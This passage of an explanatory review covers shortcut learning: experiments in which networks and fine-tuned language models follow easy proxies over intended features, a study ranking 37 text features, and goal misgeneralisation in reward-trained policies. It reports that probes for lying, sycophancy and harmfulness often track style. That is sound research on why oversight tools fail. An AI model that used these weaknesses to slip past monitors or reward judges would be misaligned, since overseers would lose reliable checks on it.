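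The gradient weights described at the start of this section depend only on the loss, so none of these changes affect them. In a network of any size, examples that the proxy already fits contribute little to the gradient, while counterexamples keep almost their full weight. Theory can't predict how many counterexamples a particular pretrained model needs, because nobody has measured how many bits separate correctness from tone in such a model. Researchers have instead counted the counterexamples directly in experiments on language models.

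## Experiments with planted features in images and synthetic data

In ordinary data, nobody knows exactly which features predict the label or how well, so experimenters build datasets in which they plant an easy feature and a harder one. After training, they can scramble one feature at a time and see whether the network's output changes.

### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built inputs from 50 numbers, each of which perfectly predicts the label by itself. One number is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples, so a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five intervals, or "slabs", so separating them takes four thresholds. By the paper's definition, a feature that needs fewer thresholds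 is simpler.

To test whether a trained network used a feature, the researchers replaced its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. The feature kept its usual distribution of values but no longer predicted the label. Scrambling the one-threshold feature reduced the AUC, a measure of how well the network's scores separate the two classes, to 0.5, which is chance. Scrambling all 49 slab features at once left the AUC at 1.0 and barely changed the distribution of scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave the same result. A wide network still ignored the slabs when there were 249 of them. But when the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

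In the image version, each input is a handwritten digit (from MNIST) stacked on top of a small photograph (from CIFAR-10). One class always shows a zero above a car, and the other always shows a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on their scores. When trained on the photographs alone, one of the four distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

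In both datasets the features always agree, so the networks could ignore the harder one without doing worse in training. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested a simple feature that predicted at most 95% of labels, while each of the other features, with seven slabs, still predicted all of them. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new data and about 50% once the simple feature was scrambled. A grid search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Accuracy on the training set was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple feature, but in a way that did not generalize. Ignoring the slabs made them less accurate than they could have been, since the same networks scored 100% on new data after training on the slabs alone.

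### Whether the loss function is to blame

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to standard training procedures such as stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), objected that the cause may be cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss. The reviewer pointed to earlier work that had changed this loss and got networks to learn more than the simplest solution.

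The paper's theorem is some evidence against this. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with hinge loss instead of cross-entropy on one simple feature, one three-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the three-slab feature have barely moved from their random starting values. But the hinge loss is exactly zero for any example with a large enough margin, so it cuts off the gradient for learning the harder feature more abruptly than cross-entropy does. The theorem shows that the effect doesn't require cross-entropy, but it doesn't settle whether a loss that discouraged large margins would prevent it.

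*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the loss can matter even in a linear model. Each input has 300 numbers. One is the label itself, another is a proxy that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data, and the other 298 are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

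On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The proxy is ten times as large as the label input, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The model can then memorise the roughly 100 exceptions with small weights spread over the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that, when exceptions are few and noise inputs are many, this combination has smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the label input. They also prove that if a model has fewer inputs than examples and gives every example the same margin, it must use the label input alone. They therefore propose losses that start rising again once a margin passes a threshold. On several vision and language tasks, these losses reduced reliance on the proxy without requiring it to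 be marked in the training data.

Memorised exceptions would also explain the gap between training and test accuracy in the noisy slab experiment. But a preference for large margins can't explain all of Shah and colleagues' results. In their data, the boundary furthest from the examples uses every feature, but the networks learned a much closer one that used only the simplest feature.

Architecture also affects the simplicity bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work that found a preference for simple functions even in untrained networks, where the ReLU activation seems to be critical. It treats the activation function as something to learn for each dataset and identifies tasks on which the usual ReLU is a poor choice. The evidence therefore doesn't single out gradient descent as the cause, since the loss and the architecture each change the size of the bias.

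### Trading predictivity against availability

Shah and colleagues' features differ in kind, so it is hard to say how much easier one is than another. Hermann and colleagues controlled availability numerically. For each example, they drew two hidden values, converted each into a direction in a 100-dimensional input, and multiplied the proxy's direction by a chosen factor. The intended feature's predictivity was always 0.9, and the proxy's was equal or lower. They counted as bias only the reliance on the proxy that exceeded an optimal classifier's.

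When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias increased with network depth. It was much smaller in networks without a nonlinear activation, and a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it.

The paper's theory gives a rough estimate of how much more amplified a less predictive feature must be for a network to prefer it. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class average from zero, measured in standard deviations. A larger μ means a more predictive feature. In an approximation of a very wide ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A predictivity of 0.99 corresponds to a μ of about 2.33, and 0.90 to about 1.28. In this approximation, the output is therefore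 more sensitive to a proxy that is right 90% of the time than to an intended signal that is right 99% of the time if the proxy's amplification is more than about 1.8 times as large. The result shows which feature the output is more sensitive to, but not by how much. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it may be very small.

Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no such bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model was badly biased. The results probably differ because Puli and colleagues' model had 298 spare noise inputs that it could use to memorise exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, and their classes overlap, so a linear model has no spare inputs for memorising exceptions and its best solution doesn't depend on how the features are scaled.

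Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. They then used Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, and varied how well the background predicted the label while the bird stayed 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with conflicting backgrounds fell far more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those images. At least part of the network's reliance on the background therefore comes from the background's size and colour, regardless of how well it predicts the bird.

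### Whether the harder feature is absent or unused

A network may represent a feature without ever using it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this by refitting the last layer on a small set of images that contained every combination of label and proxy in equal numbers. They froze all the other layers, so any improvement had to come from information the network already extracted.

They trained randomly initialised networks on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The cars and trucks were hard to recover after fully confounded training. When counterexamples made up 1% of the training data, they could be recovered with almost the accuracy of a network trained only on the photographs. A network can thus learn to represent a feature from fewer counterexamples than it needs for its output to follow that feature.

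After fully confounded training, successful decoding is weak evidence that the network learned the harder feature from those data, because frozen features can be useful for a task that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on the top digits alone (zero or one) and then refitting the last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom half was another digit (seven or nine), 92.1% when it was an item of clothing and 61.4% when it was a car or truck.

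On standard benchmarks, refitting the last layer greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, usually at some cost to the average.

| Benchmark | Proxy | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
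| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether training methods designed to resist proxies produce better features. One such method, group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, the accuracies were 90.0% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO's advantage had therefore come mostly from better weighting of features that ordinary training also learned.

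Much of this success came from pretraining. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer on a network pretrained on ImageNet, without any training on the Waterbirds training set, the network scored 88.2% on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to only 92.9%, and for a larger pretrained network the gain was 0.3 points. Randomly initialised networks did poorly on Waterbirds and on a satellite-image benchmark. The Waterbirds results therefore show that a network can keep a feature it already had when trained on confounded data, but not that it can learn the feature from such data. On the other image benchmarks, training on the task did improve the features.

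Pretrained networks also don't show the all-or-nothing reliance of the slab experiments. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier, trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples, still reached 38.4% accuracy on its worst group. A second network, trained to name the background with the bird as the proxy, reached 36.1%. A network that followed only the proxy would have had close to zero accuracy on that group, so both networks made some use of their intended features. The researchers also found that a Waterbirds network's score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

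Refitting requires someone to know what the proxy is and to collect correctly labelled examples of every combination of proxy and intended signal, including the rare ones. The company from the earlier sections would need confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones in the same numbers as confident correct and hesitant wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results from refitting on held-out examples than on examples the network had already trained on. They point to a later method that avoids balanced groups by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss, but the held-out set must still include counterexamples.

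### Easy features take up more of the representation

Researchers sometimes judge what a network computes from the largest patterns in its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show how this can mislead. They trained one network to output two features separately, so the features were not alternative ways to predict the same label. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both outputs were perfectly accurate on new data.

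Although the network computed the hard feature without error, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so anyone who looked only at that plot would wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the hard one.

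Part of the gap came from the order of learning, and it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first. Another part came from the many ways a network can encode a hard feature. The gap disappeared when they taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. The bias also had exceptions. Residual image networks (ResNets) represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape took longest to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

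The fact that a feature accounts for only a small share of a network's activity is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it. Scrambling the feature, as Shah and colleagues did, directly tests whether the output depends on it.

### Two ways to force the network to use more

Refitting requires someone to identify the proxy. Tiwari and Shenoy's feature sieve (2023) is meant to avoid this requirement, on the assumption that the unwanted feature is the easy one. The method alternates between two steps. It trains a small classifier attached to an early layer to predict the label, then adjusts the early layers until that classifier no longer can. This removes whatever the early layers make easy to read, so the later layers have to use something else. Tiwari and Shenoy reported gains on several image benchmarks for biased data. But because the sieve selects features only by how easy they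 are, it will remove the intended signal if that is the easy one.

Addepalli and colleagues (2022) began with the network's last layer, adding a penalty that is small only if the final features can be reconstructed from the class scores. Reconstruction would be impossible if the layer used few of the features, so the penalty pushes it to spread its weight across more of them. They then held this layer fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the network, which improved accuracy on data that differed from the training set. The method can use only features that the network already represents. It is also limited when there are few scores from which to reconstruct the features, as with two classes or a judge that outputs a single number.

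### Newer experiments on parity and on training noise

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) planted features that are much harder to learn than slabs and compared transformers with simple feed-forward networks. Each feature is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among half the bits is odd or even. The network isn't told which half matters, and no single bit gives any information about the label. Lengthening the string makes the feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

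One experiment paired an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature that varied in length from 6 to 12 bits and in predictivity from chance to perfect. With 80,000 or more training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when it was longer. This considerably qualifies the older claim that networks ignore a harder signal when an easy proxy is available. However, the transformers trained for longer when they had more data.

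The older pattern returned in an experiment with six features: five short ones that were only 60% predictive, and a sixth that was always right. After training on 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the data almost perfectly but struggled to use the sixth feature when it had 10 or more bits. When the five weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks could use the sixth until it reached 14 bits. Easier proxies did less harm in this experiment, perhaps because longer strings also gave the networks more to memorise.

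More data didn't reliably improve the transformers' accuracy. On a single 18-bit feature with no proxy, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps scored 75.7% with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000. Its accuracy on the larger training set was also at chance, so it hadn't learned anything in that time. With 100,000 steps, it scored 100% on the 80,000 examples. Compression arguments about how much data would justify learning the harder rule don't account for this training time. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward networks and used different regularisation and learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

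Li and colleagues, whose networks learned colour before digits, examined what changes the networks' reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased this reliance, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches, which make the gradient steps noisier, reduced it. Their theory predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the proxy and small batches favour the intended signal, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. The effect of batch size is probably not general, because Shah and colleagues included batch size in their grid search and still found no setting that made their networks use the slabs.

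### What planted features leave open about natural ones

Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that someone can always construct a dataset on which a learner that prefers simple rules will fail. Shah and colleagues showed that a network can completely ignore the harder-to-learn feature, but they chose the gap in difficulty between the features, and their experiments don't measure how often such gaps occur elsewhere.

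Planted features are also unusually easy to separate. A researcher can replace the top half of an image, or scramble one coordinate, without changing the rest. Texture and shape in a photograph are harder to separate, and refitting the last layer works less well on them. When the two conflict, a standard ImageNet network follows shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its last layer on images with altered textures, whereas a network trained entirely on such images reaches 81.4%. Refitting also barely helped on a benchmark of chest X-rays, where the proxy is a drain that doctors insert to treat the condition being diagnosed. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already weighted the features correctly there.

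*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that, on natural data, a network can do worse on one group of examples because that group is more complex for it, even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut. Adding counterexamples wouldn't fix this, because there is no proxy to separate from the label.

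## Language-model classifiers: which of two confounded features wins

Neglect of the intended signal is harder to explain in pretrained language models than in networks that start from random weights, because pretrained models already have many features. For example, after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) to judge whether one sentence implies another, Google's early language model BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. The training data did contain counterexamples, since 10% of the pairs with this overlap were not implications. BERT also represented the better feature, who did what to whom, which a probe (a small classifier trained on frozen activations) could recover with over 90% accuracy.

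Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses: how extractable the intended feature is relative to the proxy, and how many counterexamples the training data contain. They measured extractability in bits, much as Marty and colleagues later measured description length, so an easily learned feature requires few bits.

The first test used a small recurrent network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 360 bits. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, at about 290 bits, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, at about 398,000 bits, the network kept relying on the proxy even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

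Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 sets of generated English sentences. The intended feature was a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and the proxy was a feature such as sentence length or a particular word. For each set, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the rule was more extractable relative to the proxy (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the rule was easier to extract than the proxy, models learned it without any counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to training by reward.

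The researchers did not vary a feature's extractability to measure the effect, so, as they point out, the relationship may not be causal. Their counterexamples were all sentences that contained the proxy but broke the rule, like confident wrong answers. The English test sets had no sentences that followed the rule without the proxy, like hesitant correct answers, so a model that required both the rule and the proxy would have passed.

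### One rating per feature

In a much larger study in 2026, a researcher used an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to test 37 features of text against each other. A human designed the experiments and wrote them up, and AI did most of the work of running them. Some features were stylistic, such as whether the text was in Spanish or English, or was confident or hedged. Others concerned content, such as false claims or harmful advice, and a few were marks added to the text, such as a random string of characters.

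For each pair of features, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote passages with every combination of values, drawing both classes from the same pool of topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the labels. The researcher trained a classifier on two opposite cells of the resulting two-by-two grid, for example Spanish code against English prose, and tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a grid. The researcher trained on each of these twice, reversing the pairing the second time, for a total of 1,326 contests. Because the two features were fully confounded in the training data, "winning" means only that the classifier followed that feature when the two conflicted.

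The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One method was full fine-tuning, which trained all the model's weights and had it answer X or Y after reading the passage. The other method trained a linear probe on the unmodified model's activations, averaged over the passage.

The margin of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows one feature over the other in the two held-out cells. Its unit is the nat, and a margin of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1. The study gives each feature a strength s such that

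margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B,

much as chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players. If A beats B by 4 nats and B beats C by 3, A should beat C by about 7. Nothing guarantees that 37 numbers can summarise hundreds of contests in this way, so the researcher left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The contests were also highly transitive: when A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Passage length picked the winner only 53% of the time, so it can't explain the ratings.

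Ratings also transferred between models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, which came from three developers and had up to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning rankings agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. Availability depends on the network, but it seems to vary little among these models, which all learned from large amounts of text.

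The strongest features included leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) and the choice between Spanish and English, both of which affect nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. "Lying" meant that the passage made at least one clearly false factual claim, regardless of tone or intent, which is close to what the company's judge of correct answers has to detect. If false answers in the training data also differ from true ones in style, a classifier trained on them will probably learn the style. Choosing a different layer for the probe doesn't solve this, because lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every depth.

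### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a few lines of algebra account for the ratings. Suppose that a passage's average activation is a baseline c, plus or minus a vector **a** for the first feature, and plus or minus a vector **b** for the second. The two training classes then have the averages c + **a** + **b** and c − **a** − **b**. A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along the difference between them, which is the direction **a** + **b**. A held-out passage with conflicting features has the activation c + **a** − **b**, so its score relative to the baseline is

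(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖².

The cross terms cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature moves the average activation further. A feature's strength is the squared length of its vector, so one number per feature is enough. If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, the score is 3² − 2² = 5, whatever the angle between them. The formula doesn't include whether people care about the feature or how reliably the model represents it.

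Reversing the pairing gives (**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**), which is the same number, so the direction of the correlation between the two features shouldn't matter. It hardly mattered for probes, but it sometimes did for fine-tuned models. When trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood, but when trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. The researcher could not find what determines when the direction matters.

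The algebra is only approximate even for probes, because it assumes that features add up and ignores where in the passage they occur, and it describes fine-tuning less well. Planted marks, such as a random string that occurs once, were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. The two methods' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.63, so a developer can't safely use a probe to predict what a fine-tuned judge will learn.

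### Naming the feature in the prompt

Unlike an image network, a language model can read a description of the intended feature. The researcher included such a description in the training prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same format, this shifted the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which that feature had been losing. The model shifted away from some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. A shift towards a feature did not necessarily make it win, and the study does not report how often the winner changed.

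The instruction barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have changed how the model processed it. The same instruction preceded both classes, so anything it added equally to both would cancel out of the difference that the probe learns. Prompts can strongly affect probes when they create that difference. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied deception probes trained on a contrasting pair of instructions and found that the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance.

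The prompt can name the proxy instead. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. The prompt told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, but only during training. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

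Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that such a prompt already makes the model show the unwanted trait, which reduces the pressure on training to instil it. This resembles gradient starvation, with the proxy as the starved feature. If the instruction already accounts for the link between ambiance and score, the examples supply little gradient for learning it. The intended signal still gets some gradient in this setup, because ambiance doesn't determine whether a review scores 3 or 4. With fully confounded labels, the instruction might starve both features. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a separate sycophancy experiment, Wichers and colleagues found that replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" made the method much less effective.

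Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested the effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt, without further training. They gave two versions of GPT-3 16 labelled examples in which two features agreed, then tested the models on texts where the features conflicted. For the version trained to follow instructions, adding a sentence that named the less usual feature, such as genre or length, raised the rate at which the model followed that feature from 30.5% to 54.7%. Turning half the examples into counterexamples instead raised it to 51.6%. The original GPT-3 followed the named feature slightly less often with the instruction. Even in the instruction-trained version, naming worked far better for a feature like genre than for length, and no method consistently overcame a strong preference for another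 feature.

Developers can also fine-tune models to obey instructions about which features to use or ignore, as in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024).

### Stronger signals, larger models and more evidence

If lying loses to other features because a single false claim is easy to miss, more blatant lies should help. The researcher tested this by rewriting passages to strengthen the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence false. One flat-toned rewrite claimed that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. A model fine-tuned on data in which the emotional passages were the false ones still labelled it "not emotional", by a margin of 5.6 nats. Across features, strengthening the losing feature moved fine-tuned models towards it by an average of 3.7 nats. This flipped 58% of near-ties, but not contests with a margin of 10 nats or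 more. Probes moved by an average of 0.22 nats, and only one of 663 results flipped.

In Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times larger, fine-tuning raised the ratings of all the safety-related features, harmfulness by a lot and the others by less. Naming the feature worked well for all of them at this size, including lying. A larger model has learned more facts, so it can recognise more false claims. This may explain the result for lying, but the study didn't test this.

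The researcher also added counterexamples labelled according to the weaker feature. In both fine-tuning and probing, the result depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the data, which fits the compression account in the theory section. If this holds generally, collecting more ordinary data would make little difference to which feature wins, even though it dilutes the counterexamples.

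Another experiment added an entire third cell of the grid, labelled by the weaker feature, to the training data and tested the classifier only on the fourth. This moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the proxy was leetspeak, adding the third cell made almost no difference.

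The company from the earlier sections could easily end up with examples in only three of the four cells. Suppose it collects many confident wrong answers and labels them bad, but has no hesitant correct ones. The rules "good if correct" and "good if correct and confident" would both fit all its data, because only hesitant correct answers can distinguish them. A developer who collects only the more alarming counterexamples, the confident wrong answers, may therefore get a judge that still penalises hedging.

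### Preference training gives the same winners

Companies usually train their judges on preferences rather than on labels such as X and Y. On an earlier set of 21 features, the researcher trained reward models on preferences in which quality and style varied together. The style features that had won when models were trained on labels also determined the reward models' scores. A related check on all 37 features replaced the label with a numerical output like a reward model's, and mostly the same features won.

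The researcher also trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for instance to reply cheerfully to one and gloomily to the other, and observed which feature triggered the behaviour when the two conflicted. One version used ordinary fine-tuning on example replies. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. On a scale from −1 (the behaviour always follows the feature that lost the labelling test) to +1 (it always follows the feature that won), ordinary fine-tuning scored +0.81 and DPO +0.80, which means the behaviour followed the winning feature about 90% of the time. Both scores come from feature pairs with clearly different strengths, where the behaviour is most likely to match the labelling result.

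When two features had similar strengths, the results were much less consistent. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier used.

### How reliable the ratings are

The researcher rates the study's rigour slightly below that of an interim report from a research training programme. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, because AI wrote so much of the code and nobody reviewed it in detail, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry is the passages, which the researcher only spot-checked. One AI model wrote nearly all of them, so a feature's strength may partly reflect how that model expresses it. The ratings also describe only contests between two features, and the agreement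 between probes and fine-tuning only partly held in an experiment with six features and six classes.

Independent work on existing datasets supports the finding about harmfulness, at least for probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on requests from the same datasets but never exceeded 43.4% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, and probes on Llama 3.1 70B did no better than those on much smaller models. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. Paraphrasing the requests to remove the typical phrasing raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore learned the typical phrasing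 of harmful requests more than their harmful content.

If probes fail because unrelated features move the activations more than the target feature does, removing the directions of those unrelated features should help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tried something similar. It recorded how a model's activations changed when the model played harmless and harmful characters, then trained deception and sycophancy probes using only the few main directions of change. These probes generalised better across datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

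The Redwood scaffold study concludes that fine-tuning may be easier to steer than a probe when developers can't remove a confound. Fine-tuning isn't the better choice for every task, though. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), which tested detection of AI-written text from generators not seen in training, a probe on the original model achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's improvement over chance, and what fine-tuning added did not generalise. The easy feature, how typical the text was according to the model, was also the useful one for this task. Fully fine-tuned detectors still outperformed probes on four of five architectures when both methods had the same data.

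### Cases where the more abstract feature wins

Language models don't always rely on the most superficial feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 confounded tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature, such as the form of the main verb, with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They compared versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words.

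Most versions could learn either feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. But when both predicted the label, versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words often chose grammar without counterexamples, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. The models thus needed far less text to learn to represent a feature than to learn to prefer it. More pretraining also reduced the number of counterexamples needed. The billion-word models switched to grammar when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data, while the 10- and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%. The million-word models never fully switched.

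The type of surface feature mattered too. The largest model usually relied on grammar rather than the word "the", and most versions ignored sentence length. But all of them relied much more on capitalisation than on grammar. Capitalisation, like leetspeak, changes the whole text.

Si and colleagues found a similar difference between the original GPT-3 and an instruction-trained version. Both followed sentiment over punctuation, length or individual words. But on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the original tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version followed the intended feature. Instruction training may have included similar tasks and so already taught the model which feature people usually mean.

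Sentiment and grammar are abstract too, so abstractness doesn't explain why lying ranks so low. A more plausible explanation is that sentiment and grammar help a model predict the next word in almost any text, while the truth of a particular claim often doesn't. More pretraining might therefore strengthen the truth feature more slowly than it strengthened the grammar feature, which would fit the modest gain for lying in the 27-billion-parameter model.

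## Policies trained by reward when a proxy is present

A classifier gets a label for each input, whereas a policy, which may be a language model or an agent in a game, gets a numerical reward for the action it tries. Training makes the action more likely if the reward was higher than expected. The reward rates the outcome but doesn't identify which feature of the situation made the action a good one. If a coin always lies beside the far wall of a game level, running to the wall and running to the coin earn the same reward, and that reward is correct every time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in all the training situations. It proves that training in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal.

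A counterexample also corrects a policy less directly than it corrects a classifier. A label gives the classifier the right answer, but a reward only scores what the policy tried, so the policy has to try the right behaviour before the reward can reinforce it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a language model with a sparse reward can't learn a behaviour it never samples, although a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach it such a behaviour.

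A policy's behaviour also determines much of its training data, which can create a proxy that wasn't there before. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. The signal then disappears, so the agent has to remember it. But once the agent consistently takes a different path for each colour, it can infer the colour from its position and forget the signal without losing reward. Position predicts the goal only because of the agent's own habits, so when the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

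### Rewarding a language model for positive or negative text

Lovering and colleagues found that the feature a classifier relies on depends on how extractable it is and how many counterexamples there are. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds for policies. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue the openings of film reviews. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward was higher for positive text if the prompt contained an intended feature, and higher for negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the proxy was the word "review" after the rating.

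Like Lovering and colleagues, they measured each feature's description length in bits. They defined relative extractability as

description length of the proxy / description length of the intended feature.

A value below 1 means the intended feature is harder to extract than the proxy. The counterexample share p is the fraction of training prompts that contain the proxy but not the intended feature. Half of the remaining prompts had both features and half had neither.

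Without counterexamples, policies did better on prompts where the features conflicted if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. The easiest intended features needed no counterexamples. Harder ones needed more:

| Intended feature | Proxy | Relative extractability | Share p needed for high reward on proxy-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
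| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

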